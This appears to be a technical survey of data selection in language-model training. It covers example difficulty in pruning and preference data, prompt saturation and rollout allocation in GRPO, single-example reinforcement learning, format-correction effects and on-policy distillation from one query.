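In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues made an influential proposal to keep easy examples when data are scarce and hard ones when data are plentiful. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derives a sharper version for a linear classifier with N features and P training examples, where the hard examples are those nearest to a reference boundary.

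With squared-error loss and many more examples (P) than features (N), training on all the data gives a test error proportional to √(N/P). Training on only the 2N hardest examples gives an error proportional to N/P, the best possible rate. For 40 features, that means keeping 80 examples, however large P is. When P is much smaller than N, keeping some fraction of the easiest examples is better, provided the reference boundary is accurate. If it is inaccurate, using all the data is best.

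The result for plentiful data assumes correct labels and an accurate reference boundary. It also depends on the loss. Squared error gives weight to every example, so pruning has to focus training on the boundary examples, which logistic loss does by itself.

In language models, which examples are best to keep also depends on model size and length of training. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, used the same 12,000 maths questions throughout and varied only the answers. For each question, they took answers from two stronger models and selected the one to which the student model assigned either the highest or the lowest probability. After one pass through the data, students of every size did better on nearly all of ten tests when trained on the high-probability answers.

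After five passes, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, still did better with the likely answers, scoring 57.6% on one maths test against 44.4% with the unlikely ones. The student with 8 billion parameters now did better with the unlikely answers on nine of the ten tests. Its margins were mostly small, such as 93.0% against 92.0%, and each figure is the best of 20 checkpoints, so the reversal is less certain than the result for small models. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) also found that easy data helped small models in reinforcement learning, where leaving out the hardest maths problems improved results even on fairly hard ones.

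The dispute is most direct over preference data, where each example is a pair of answers with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs. It weights each pair's gradient as logistic regression does, but uses the implicit reward gap as the margin. This gap measures how strongly the model already favours the marked answer. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that pairs with a small gap are the most valuable because they produce stronger gradients.

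Preference pairs whose answers are labelled the wrong way round can have the strongest gradients, so a stronger gradient does not always mean a more useful example. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that leaving out difficult pairs improved DPO for four models on two datasets. The benefit was larger on the dataset known to contain mislabelled pairs. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult ones.

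Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to settle the question by assuming a perfect source of reward scores. Pairs with large gaps in true quality were consistently better for training, especially for small models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full set. But when the gap in true quality is small, the two answers are about equally good, so a model can learn little from comparing them. A small implicit gap can also mean that the model hasn't yet learned a clear difference. The opposing results therefore come partly from measuring different kinds of difficulty.

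### Whether attribution should guide pre-training

Data attribution could in principle select pre-training documents too. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that it should, but not by giving more weight to the documents that ranked highest in the past. A document that helped a model acquire an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and another may become useful only after the model has learned something else. For example, the Wikipedia passage in *MATES* lost its first place as training went on.

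Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find properties that useful documents share, then testing those properties as selection rules on new data. The rules would have to outperform less compute-intensive filters at equal total compute, including the compute used for attribution. The researchers have not run this comparison, and they accept that losing it would refute their position. They also note that selection can stop helping in long runs, because unfiltered text can become the better choice once a model has repeated a filtered dataset many times.

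### Sufficiency without dependence

If a model trained on a pruned set performs as well as one trained on the full data, the pruned set is sufficient for the behaviour tested, with that model and that amount of training. In fine-tuning, it is sufficient only in combination with what the model learned earlier. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B reached 60.4% on MMLU with 1,350 selected examples, the same as with all 270,000. It reached 57.0% with 1,350 random examples, so most of that score didn't depend on which examples were used.

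To test whether the model depends on the 1,350 selected examples, one would train on the other 268,650 and compare the result with training after removing a random 1,350. The score would probably change very little, because the remaining examples are likely to include many similar ones. If two sets with no examples in common are each sufficient, and extra data do no harm, then neither set is necessary, because removing one leaves the other.

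When training on a subset beats training on the full data, the full-data result depends on the discarded examples, which were lowering it. But those examples often make up 90% or more of the dataset, so the result doesn't depend on just a few. An unchanged average score can also hide losses. A model trained on a pruned corpus could match the original on every benchmark and still fail to give the year a small museum was founded.

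Removal experiments can show that influence is much less concentrated than a ranking suggests. In a 2025 experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe, Coalson and colleagues ranked training documents by their estimated influence on a small language model's toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity much more, but a penalty pushes the model away from those tokens, so this doesn't show that the toxicity depended on them.

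## How reinforcement learning narrows to a few prompts and rollouts

In reinforcement learning, much of the data can have no effect on training even if nobody removes it. The model writes answers to a set of prompts and each answer gets a reward, but a prompt's rewards change the model only if they differ between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt.

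### How GRPO weights each answer

One step of GRPO goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each prompt, sample a group of G answers, called rollouts, from the current model.
2. Give each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. Calculate each rollout's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Update the parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

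If we leave out some safeguards, a prompt q contributes Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(oᵢ | q) to the update, where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout oᵢ and π(oᵢ | q) is the probability the model gives that rollout. The advantage is therefore the rollout's weight in the update, and it can be negative. Many versions also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

If all the rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero. The prompt's reward then produces no gradient, whether the model got everything right or everything wrong, and only the penalty still acts. Researchers call such a set of rollouts a zero-variance group. The table shows what happens in a group of eight rollouts. The effective number of rollouts is calculated from absolute values.

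| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total absolute advantage | Effective number of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 | 3.5 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 | 6 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 | 3.5 |

The advantages in a group add to zero, so the correct rollouts account for half of the total absolute advantage and the wrong ones account for the other half. If only one of eight rollouts is correct, it accounts for half by itself. The prompt's total is largest when four of the eight are correct, and each rollout then has an absolute advantage of 1.

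A lone failure gets as much weight as a lone success. On a prompt that the model nearly always solves, the lone failure may be a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejected, and the update then pushes hardest against that answer. Graded rewards bring a similar risk. If seven rollouts score 1 and the eighth scores 0.94, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

Some versions of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation, which removes this last effect. With 0/1 rewards and a group of eight, a lone success then has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. The success still holds half of the group's total absolute advantage, but that total is only 1.75, compared with 4 for an evenly split group. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves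 that, for this version, the expected squared length of a prompt's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), where p is the pass rate (the chance that a rollout is correct) and G is the group size. This expected squared length is about 25 times as large for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 as for one with a pass rate of 0.99.

Most of that difference comes from how often a group contains both a success and a failure. For G rollouts at a pass rate of p, the probability of this is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, it is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5, 57% at 0.9, and 8% at either 0.99 or 0.01. Prompts that are far too hard therefore drop out in the same way as prompts the model has mastered.

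### How a run runs out of prompts

Suppose a training set has 30 prompts, all with a pass rate of 0.5, and the model writes eight rollouts for each. At first, nearly every group is mixed and the prompts contribute about equally. Later, 25 prompts have a pass rate of 0.99 and the other five are still at 0.5. One pass through the set then produces about seven mixed groups on average. The five harder prompts account for 78% of the expected total absolute advantage, up from 17%, and the effective number of prompts has fallen from 30 to about 8.

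A prompt that drops out like this is saturated, but the finished model may still depend on what it learned from that prompt earlier.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues attribute a failed training run to saturation. They wanted VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests more reliably. They first ran GRPO on 30 prompts, with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Over 300 steps, they used each prompt about 80 times and saw no learning.

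During training, the model also received an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Latif and colleagues argue that this made uniform groups likely, because a harmful request could produce eight clean refusals and a benign one eight equally helpful answers. Once a prompt's results were all the same, it stopped contributing to the update, and the few prompts that still had mixed results dominated.

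They then enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts and report that GRPO learned only after that change. The evidence that it learned anything useful is weak. Average reward on 40 validation prompts rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, but the model still had the safety instruction in that test. Without the instruction, the trained model gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% before training, which is no detectable change. Runs on smaller sets ended with higher unsafe rates, such as 21.3% with 30 prompts and 17.4% with 500. The larger set may therefore have prevented damage more than it improved safety, although Latif and colleagues don't say whether these runs otherwise used the same settings.

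They also did not report how many groups were uniform, so saturation is a plausible but untested explanation. The safety instruction would also produce uniform groups in a set of 1,000 prompts. The main difference is repetition, since training visits each of the 1,000 prompts only two or three times in 300 steps. Repetition can saturate prompts, but it can also cause ordinary overfitting. Counting the mixed groups at each step would help distinguish the two.

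Another method did learn from the same 30 prompts, lowering the unsafe rate to 9.9%. It makes random changes to the model's parameters, compares the average rewards of the altered models and moves the parameters towards those of the better models, while also pulling them back towards their original values. It doesn't need rewards to differ within a group, so its success is consistent with the saturation account. But it used nearly five times as many rollouts as the 1,000-prompt GRPO run, and each method had only one training run.

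### Choosing prompts with mixed results

Since uniform groups waste computation, researchers have tried several ways of finding prompts with mixed results. Some of these methods widen the set of prompts that drives learning, while others narrow it.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more prompts to replace them. More prompts then contribute to each update, but the pool of prompts that still have mixed results doesn't grow, so those prompts come up more often. The resampling also needs many extra rollouts. A later method, GRESO, avoids some of them by using results from earlier in training to skip prompts that are likely to produce uniform groups.

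The benefit of filtering seems to depend on those extra rollouts. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) compared GRESO with ordinary GRPO on four models, using the average score on six maths tests. With equal numbers of rollouts, GRESO did better on only one model, by 0.1 points. With about twice as many rollouts, it did better on all four, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Sun and colleagues instead select prompts of medium difficulty. Measuring every prompt's pass rate would take too many rollouts, so they measure it for 256 prompts and estimate the rest from their similarity to those. The estimates correlated with the true pass rates at 0.70 to 0.78. The method selected 25.4% more prompts with mixed results than random sampling did. When they also reused recent rollouts, training reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 23% to 62% less time.

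This method narrows training to prompts with a pass rate near 0.5, but the set of prompts changes during training. Training on a prompt changes its pass rate until the method stops favouring it and favours others. Sun and colleagues argue that this turnover prevents overfitting to a small subset. A prompt that the model always fails can enter the set only if training on other prompts makes it solvable.

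Prompt replay narrows the set of training prompts more directly. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) saved prompts with a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75 and reused them later with new rollouts each time. Each saved prompt could be reused up to 15 times, and saved prompts could fill up to three quarters of a batch. In three experiments with Llama and Qwen models, this reduced the number of prompts with no correct rollouts and raised accuracy faster at first.

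Accuracy then levelled off, and ordinary GRPO caught up. In two of the experiments, ordinary GRPO levelled off about two points higher when it ran for longer. Baroian and Berger suggest that the model may have overfitted to a small number of prompts. They mixed in fresh prompts because a model trained only on medium prompts can forget how to solve easy ones and never gets to try hard ones. They ran each configuration once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

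In a side test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did about as well as with the full set of 13,000. They discount this result because others had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even when the rewards are random, which also complicates claims about training on a single prompt.

### Moving rollouts instead of prompts

Another approach keeps every prompt in the batch but gives some of them more rollouts. Jiang and colleagues' method, VIGOR, starts with two rollouts per prompt. It selects the half of the prompts with the most varied rewards and gives each of them four more rollouts. It then halves this group twice more, adding eight rollouts per prompt the first time and 16 the second.

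VIGOR narrows each update considerably. In a batch of 64 prompts, 32 get two rollouts each, 16 get six, eight get 14 and eight get 30. The average is still eight per prompt, but an eighth of the prompts receive 47% of the rollouts. The first cut, after two rollouts, is also noisy, because even a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gives two equal rewards half the time.

Jiang and colleagues needed up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than ordinary GRPO to reach the same accuracy on maths problems, and 1.49 times fewer on programming problems. Final accuracy improved less, by 0.5 to 1.3 points on the maths tests and by 1.7 points on the share of programming problems solved. Choosing prompts by the variance of their rewards worked better than choosing them at random, so the gain did not come only from concentrating rollouts on fewer prompts.

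In *Learn from the Gap*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for redundancy among the rollouts for a single prompt. Their method, FastRL, compares rollouts that have the same advantage and removes those with nearly the same wording. It also samples fewer rollouts later if it has been removing many. On geometry problems with images, training was 2.07 times as fast on average, and average accuracy improved by about 1.64%.

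Removing near-copies makes the remaining rollouts more varied, but it can also increase a single rollout's share of the total absolute advantage. Suppose one rollout of eight is correct and five of the seven wrong ones are near-copies of each other. FastRL would keep one of the five, leaving three wrong rollouts. It calculates advantages before removing anything, so the correct rollout still has an advantage of +2.65 and the three wrong ones have −0.38 each. The correct rollout's share rises from 50% to 70%.

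### Choosing prompts by influence

A prompt with mixed results has a gradient, but that gradient may not help with the target task. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks training prompts by how similar their gradients are to the gradient of a small validation set. To avoid generating new rollouts for every prompt, it reuses rollouts that the original model generated before training. The method, CROPI, selects the top 10% of prompts, trains on them for 100 or 200 steps and then scores the whole pool again.

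They tested it on 47,000 maths problems. The table shows the results of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the two tests that supplied the validation problems.

| Training prompts | Average accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No training | 64.2% |
| All prompts | 69.4% |
| All prompts, with uniform groups filtered out | 66.1% |
| Random 10%, chosen again in each phase | 68.0% |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.7% |
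| Top 10% by influence, chosen again in each phase | 70.3% |

CROPI reached a given accuracy in 2.66 times fewer steps than training on all the prompts, and was about 2.2 times faster when selection time is included. Its best accuracy over 2,000 steps was only slightly higher, at 71.1% compared with 70.2%.

Selecting prompts again in each phase was essential, because selecting them only once, at the start, did worse than using all of them. As in pre-training, an example can stop being useful once the model has learned from it.

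Most of the gain did not depend on particular prompts, since training on random selections produced 3.8 of the 5.2 points that the model gained from training on all the prompts. This does not mean that a fixed 10% of the prompts would have been enough, because five random selections of 10% would together cover about 41% of the pool.

In each phase, CROPI uses only a tenth of the prompts, and it can choose only from the roughly 19,000 on which the original model had mixed results. The other 28,000 have no gradient to compare, even if the improved model would now occasionally solve some of them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

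The prompts CROPI ranked highest were not of medium difficulty. For one of the two tests, the current model's pass rate on the top 100 prompts rose from 0.75 at the start of training to 0.87 later. At 0.87, in about a third of groups of eight, every rollout would get the same reward. A pass rate near 0.5 gives the largest expected gradient, but these results suggest that the gradient's direction also matters.

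### How many successes a run needs

On a prompt that the model almost never solves, a single success would get a large weight, but most groups contain none. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured how many such successes a model needs before it learns a new action (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, November 2026). They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games so they could control how often the models had seen each action.

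In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times out of five. In 5% of games, the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failure looks the same in both cases. After one failure with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is 21%, and after two it is 57%. Switching to the hammer is better once this probability exceeds about 44%, so a player should switch after two failures.

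The researchers varied how often this switch appeared in the training games, from one in 23 decisions after two failures to one in 23,000, then ran GRPO with 102,400 attempts per run. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs and for some of them in only 19. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because its successes on other obstacles had taught it a general habit.

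When switching was too rare for any run to learn, training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. The key usually works, so the reward kept reinforcing use of the key.

One number, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

D = Σ r · (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ), summed over the problems i

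Here qᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at problem i switches and wins, N is the number of attempts in a group, and r is the number of times each problem appears. The share of runs that learned the switch rose from one in ten when D was about 10 to half at about 35 and nine in ten at about 80.

The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. The 102,400 attempts make 25,600 groups of four but only 400 groups of 256. Changed locks appear in 5% of problems, so switching can succeed in only about 20 of the 400 large groups. The model learned to switch in only one of ten runs with groups of 256, compared with nine of ten with groups of four.

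Repeating problems helped, contrary to what Latif and colleagues found. When the same 400 problems appeared eight times each, all ten runs learned the switch. The two findings are compatible because repetition adds nothing once a prompt is saturated, but gives the model another chance to solve a prompt it rarely gets right.

A larger budget also helped runs learn a rare action. When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions in the training games, no run learned it with the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times the budget. The formula had predicted 15.1. Failure at a given budget therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can't teach an action.

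Near the threshold, the outcome depends on luck. If a configuration has even odds of learning an action, two runs of it will have opposite outcomes half the time. Someone who compares two equally good methods with one run each could easily conclude that one works and the other doesn't. Splitting a fixed budget into restarts makes success less likely, because each restart discards the progress so far. Nine of ten seeds learned the switch in one long run, but only three of ten learned it in any of eight short runs with the same total budget.

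The figure of 35 applies only to this artificial world and these training settings. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed, and dividing the advantage by the standard deviation raised it by about half. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not test the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model because it did not play whole games reliably enough.

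With groups of four, 35 successful groups are about one in every 730 groups in a run. The run depends on having enough successful groups, but probably not on any particular one, because successes on different problems and obstacles all strengthen the same habit.

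## Reinforcement learning and distillation from a single example

If successes on different problems strengthen the same habit, a single problem might be enough to teach it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also gave 73.6%. Average accuracy over six maths tests was 17.6% before training, 35.7% after training on the one problem and 35.9% after training on all 1,209. Training on an algebra problem that the researchers studied more closely worked almost as well, giving 72.8% on MATH500 and 35.0% on average.

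Each training step used 128 copies of the problem. The model wrote eight answers to each copy, and GRPO compared those eight with one another. This produced 1,024 answers per step and about two million in a run of 2,000 steps, so the updates came from many different answers even though the training set had only one prompt. The method saves no compute, and Wang and colleagues note that it may need more than ordinary training.

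To choose problems, they first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every pass through the data. They then ranked the problems by the variance of that accuracy across passes, highest first. The algebra problem ranked first and the geometry problem 13th.

The algebra problem asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so it could already do nearly all the reasoning. At a 6.3% success rate, about 40% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one rewarded answer, which is enough for training to start.

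### Gains after the model has solved the problem

Training accuracy on either problem neared 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising. Average accuracy on the six tests rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the algebra problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization.

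The continued improvement in test accuracy is surprising because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is right. The proposed explanation is that the loss includes an entropy term, which rewards varied output and so causes occasional mistakes. At an accuracy of 99.5%, about five of the 128 groups in each step would contain a mistake, and a lone failure gets a large negative weight. Consistent with this, the gradient stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy term, test accuracy improved little after step 150. Including the term added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling the rollouts more randomly added another 0.8.

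The model eventually overfitted the algebra problem. By step 1,860, its answers to that problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. Its answers to the test problems were still readable, and it scored 74.0% on MATH500.

### How much of the gain is format correction

Most of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. The scoring program checks for a final answer in a marked box, and before training, the model produced one for only about 60% of the MATH500 problems. Up to 40% of its responses ended in repeated text. After 60 steps of training on the algebra problem, 97.4% of its responses had a boxed answer, and accuracy was already 69.8%. The next 1,800 steps raised accuracy by only 4.2 points.

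To measure this effect separately, the researchers trained models with a reward for any answer that the program could read, whether right or wrong. The models scored 65.0% on MATH500 when trained on all 1,209 problems and 65.4% when trained on the algebra problem alone. Wang and colleagues therefore count only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained from the geometry problem as going beyond format correction. Averaged over six tests, the figure is 7.0 of 18.1 points. The full set of problems gave the same MATH500 score as the geometry problem, so most of its gain also counts as format correction.

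Format correction here involves more than putting a box around an answer. When a second language model judged whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary grading program, so most of the responses marked wrong did not contain the correct answer.

Some of the gain doesn't require training. Putting the algebra problem and a model-written solution into the prompt raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 59.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the same prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, and training on the problem gave 79.2%.

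Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, underestimate how well the untrained models perform. Their post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* cites other evaluations that put the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at about 64% on MATH500. With that baseline, the gain from training on one problem falls from 28 points to 15. But a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues did not re-evaluate the trained models, so the true gain is uncertain.

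Format may also matter less in larger models. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) measured how much of the gain from ordinary RLVR on tests outside the training domain came from answer format. The share was 82% for four trained models with 7 billion parameters, but 2.1% for one with 32 billion. Wang and colleagues did not train any model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Testing the explanations

The researchers then changed the label or removed parts of the loss while training on the algebra problem. The table gives the best MATH500 score of any checkpoint in each run, which somewhat inflates all the results.

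| Training on the algebra problem | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Full method, label 12.8 (slightly wrong) | 74.8% |
| Full method, label 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| Full method, label 4 (wrong but learnable) | 57.0% |
| Full method, arbitrary large number as the label | 64.4% |
| Reward signal only, label 12.8 | 71.8% |
| Entropy term only | 63.4% |
| Penalties on large parameters and on change from the original model only | 39.0% |

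The reward signal alone produced nearly the whole gain, while penalties such as the one on large parameters did almost nothing by themselves. This suggests that the gain did not come from grokking, which depends heavily on such penalties. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data.

The label matters, but it doesn't have to be exact. The model has to do the same reasoning to earn the reward whether the label is 12.8 or 12.7. The untrained model occasionally answered 4, so with that label it could learn to repeat the answer, and training reinforced faulty reasoning. The model never answered with the arbitrary number, so every reward was zero. That left only the entropy term and the penalties, and the score was close to that of the entropy term alone. Training on a wrong answer that the model could learn led to a score about seven points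 lower than training with no usable answer.

Oddly, the entropy term helps even without any reward. The gain came within the first 20 steps, before the output became random, and was about as large as the gain from rewarding format. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain also comes from correcting the format.

The problem's content also contributed. When they reduced the problem to its last step, calculating the cube root of 2,048, MATH500 accuracy was 65.4%, about the same as with the format reward. They suggest that the longer problem gives the model more ways to vary its reasoning.

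### Almost any problem works

Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of 14 problems separately. Twelve of the problems raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never earned a reward on these two, because one had a wrong label and the other was too difficult.

A problem's variance ranking predicted poorly how well training on it would work. Training on two problems from the bottom ten of the 1,209 gave scores of 71.4% and 72.2%, higher than training on several from the top 20. A problem's topic was also a poor predictor. Training on one number theory problem gave 66.1% on the number theory questions in MATH500, while training on a precalculus problem gave 82.3% on the same questions.

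Four of the 12 successful problems reached only 64% to 66%, no more than the format reward did. The problems were therefore largely interchangeable for correcting format, but only some produced the additional gain.

The table gives other models' average scores on the six maths tests after training on either the algebra problem alone or all 1,209 problems.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain |
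|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |

Training on one problem came closest to matching training on the full set for the two models that specialize in mathematics. With 16 problems, the last model achieved 90% of the full set's gain and Qwen2.5-1.5B achieved 95%. The Llama result is weak evidence either way, because even training on the full set raised its score by only 2.3 points.

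### Where one problem is not enough

*Spurious Rewards* found that Qwen models can improve at maths even with random rewards. According to its figures, as quoted by Chandak and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH500 with correct rewards, 24.4 with one problem and 21.4 with random rewards. Random rewards often brought no gain in Llama and OLMo models. If rewards that carry no information work nearly as well as a correctly labelled problem, most of the gain must come from abilities the model already has.

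In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when this happens. They measured how well a model already fits a task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on a problem chosen by the variance ranking, on one or two random problems, or on a full dataset.

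| Model and test | Untrained | Selected problem | Random problems (two choices) | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 58.7%, 63.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, new-operator puzzles | 27.2% | 69.2% | 60.4%, 67.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8%, 2.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 30.5%, 33.1% | 38.6% |
| Llama, new-operator puzzles | 60.4% | 69.2% | 73.6%, 70.0% | 76.0% |
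| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8%, 0.8% | 21.0% |

Training on one problem helped where pass@k was already high, as it was for Qwen on maths and for both models on the new-operator puzzles. It did little elsewhere, although training on the full data still worked. On SynLogic, a varied set of logic puzzles, the full data raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on one or two puzzles left it between 0.8% and 2.4%.

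The selected logic puzzle was a poor test because the models never solved it at first, so it gave no training signal. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two puzzles that each model sometimes solved. The models quickly mastered these and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. This fits the finding by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues that a model learns a new action only if it succeeds with it often enough during a run. Copies of one puzzle can supply many successes, but only for the kinds of reasoning that puzzle requires.

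Memorized test questions could also explain why so little training is enough. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But Wu and colleagues found no such memorization on the new-operator puzzles, where training on one problem also helped. Leaked questions may therefore inflate the MATH500 scores without being necessary for one-problem training to work.

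The variance ranking had no consistent advantage over random choice in these experiments. The selected problem was best for Qwen on MATH500 but not for Llama on the new-operator puzzles. Wang and colleagues did find an advantage for larger selections. Training on the 16 top-ranked problems gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random ones.

GRPO also failed to learn from the 30 safety prompts that Latif and colleagues used, so the maths results may not carry over to other tasks. They did not measure why it failed.

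### One maths problem and other subjects

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on a single problem could also improve reasoning outside maths. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 140 steps and tested it on subjects including physics, biology and computer science.

| Training data | Maths | Average over all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 6.4% |
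| Full MATH training set | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| 1,389 selected maths problems | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| One geometry problem | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| One problem from another branch of maths (six tried) | 36.3% to 38.8% | 27.6% to 29.2% |
| One synthetic problem combining several sciences | 38.3% | 30.8% |

Training on a single problem usually matched training on the large sets in maths and did better in the other subjects. Li and colleagues attribute the gap in the other subjects to overfitting, because long training on many maths problems improved maths at their expense. They also found that the better single problems tended to require a wider range of mathematical skills.

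Their synthetic problem asks how many photons of a given wavelength would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The label is 2, but by the problem's figures two photons supply 598.5 kilojoules per mole and the bonds need 600, so the strict answer is 3. As with the sail problem, a nearly correct label was good enough for training.

Much of the gain outside maths probably comes from correcting the format of the model's answers. Before training, the model scored 3.3% in computer science and 0.0% in the general science category. Many of the questions are multiple choice with up to ten options, so random guessing would score higher. Just showing the model a solved algebra problem in the prompt raised its average from 6.4% to 19.4%.

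The problems also differed somewhat in their effects. Training on the geometry problem reduced maths accuracy by almost five points but raised the average over all subjects, so someone who tested only one subject could misjudge its effect.

### Distillation from one query

On-policy distillation gets much more information from each answer. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point in it. In the simplest version, each token y has the advantage

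A = log π_T(y | s) − log π_θ(y | s)

where π_T is the teacher's probability, π_θ is the student's, and the state s is the prompt plus the response so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61 and the update makes that token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, and it needs no mixture of right and wrong answers.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a single maths query, with 64 rollouts per step, and compared it with a student trained on about 17,000 queries. After 300 steps, average accuracy on three maths tests was 68.5% with one query and 69.8% with the full dataset, so the one-query student had achieved 87% of the full-data gain. By step 1,000, that share had fallen to 72%, with the one-query student at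 68.4% and the full-data student at 72.1%.

The method also worked in other areas. Training on one query closed 73% of the gap between student and teacher in programming, 66% in following instructions and 64% in using software tools. In maths, a query that the student never solved worked as well as one that it always solved.

To explain these results, Fu and colleagues measured how much of the full run's range of states the one-query run reached:

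1. Take states from eight evenly spaced positions in each response of the full-data run.
2. Represent each state by the teacher's internal activations at that point.
3. Group these representations into 200 clusters.
4. Count the clusters that the responses from a smaller set of queries reach.

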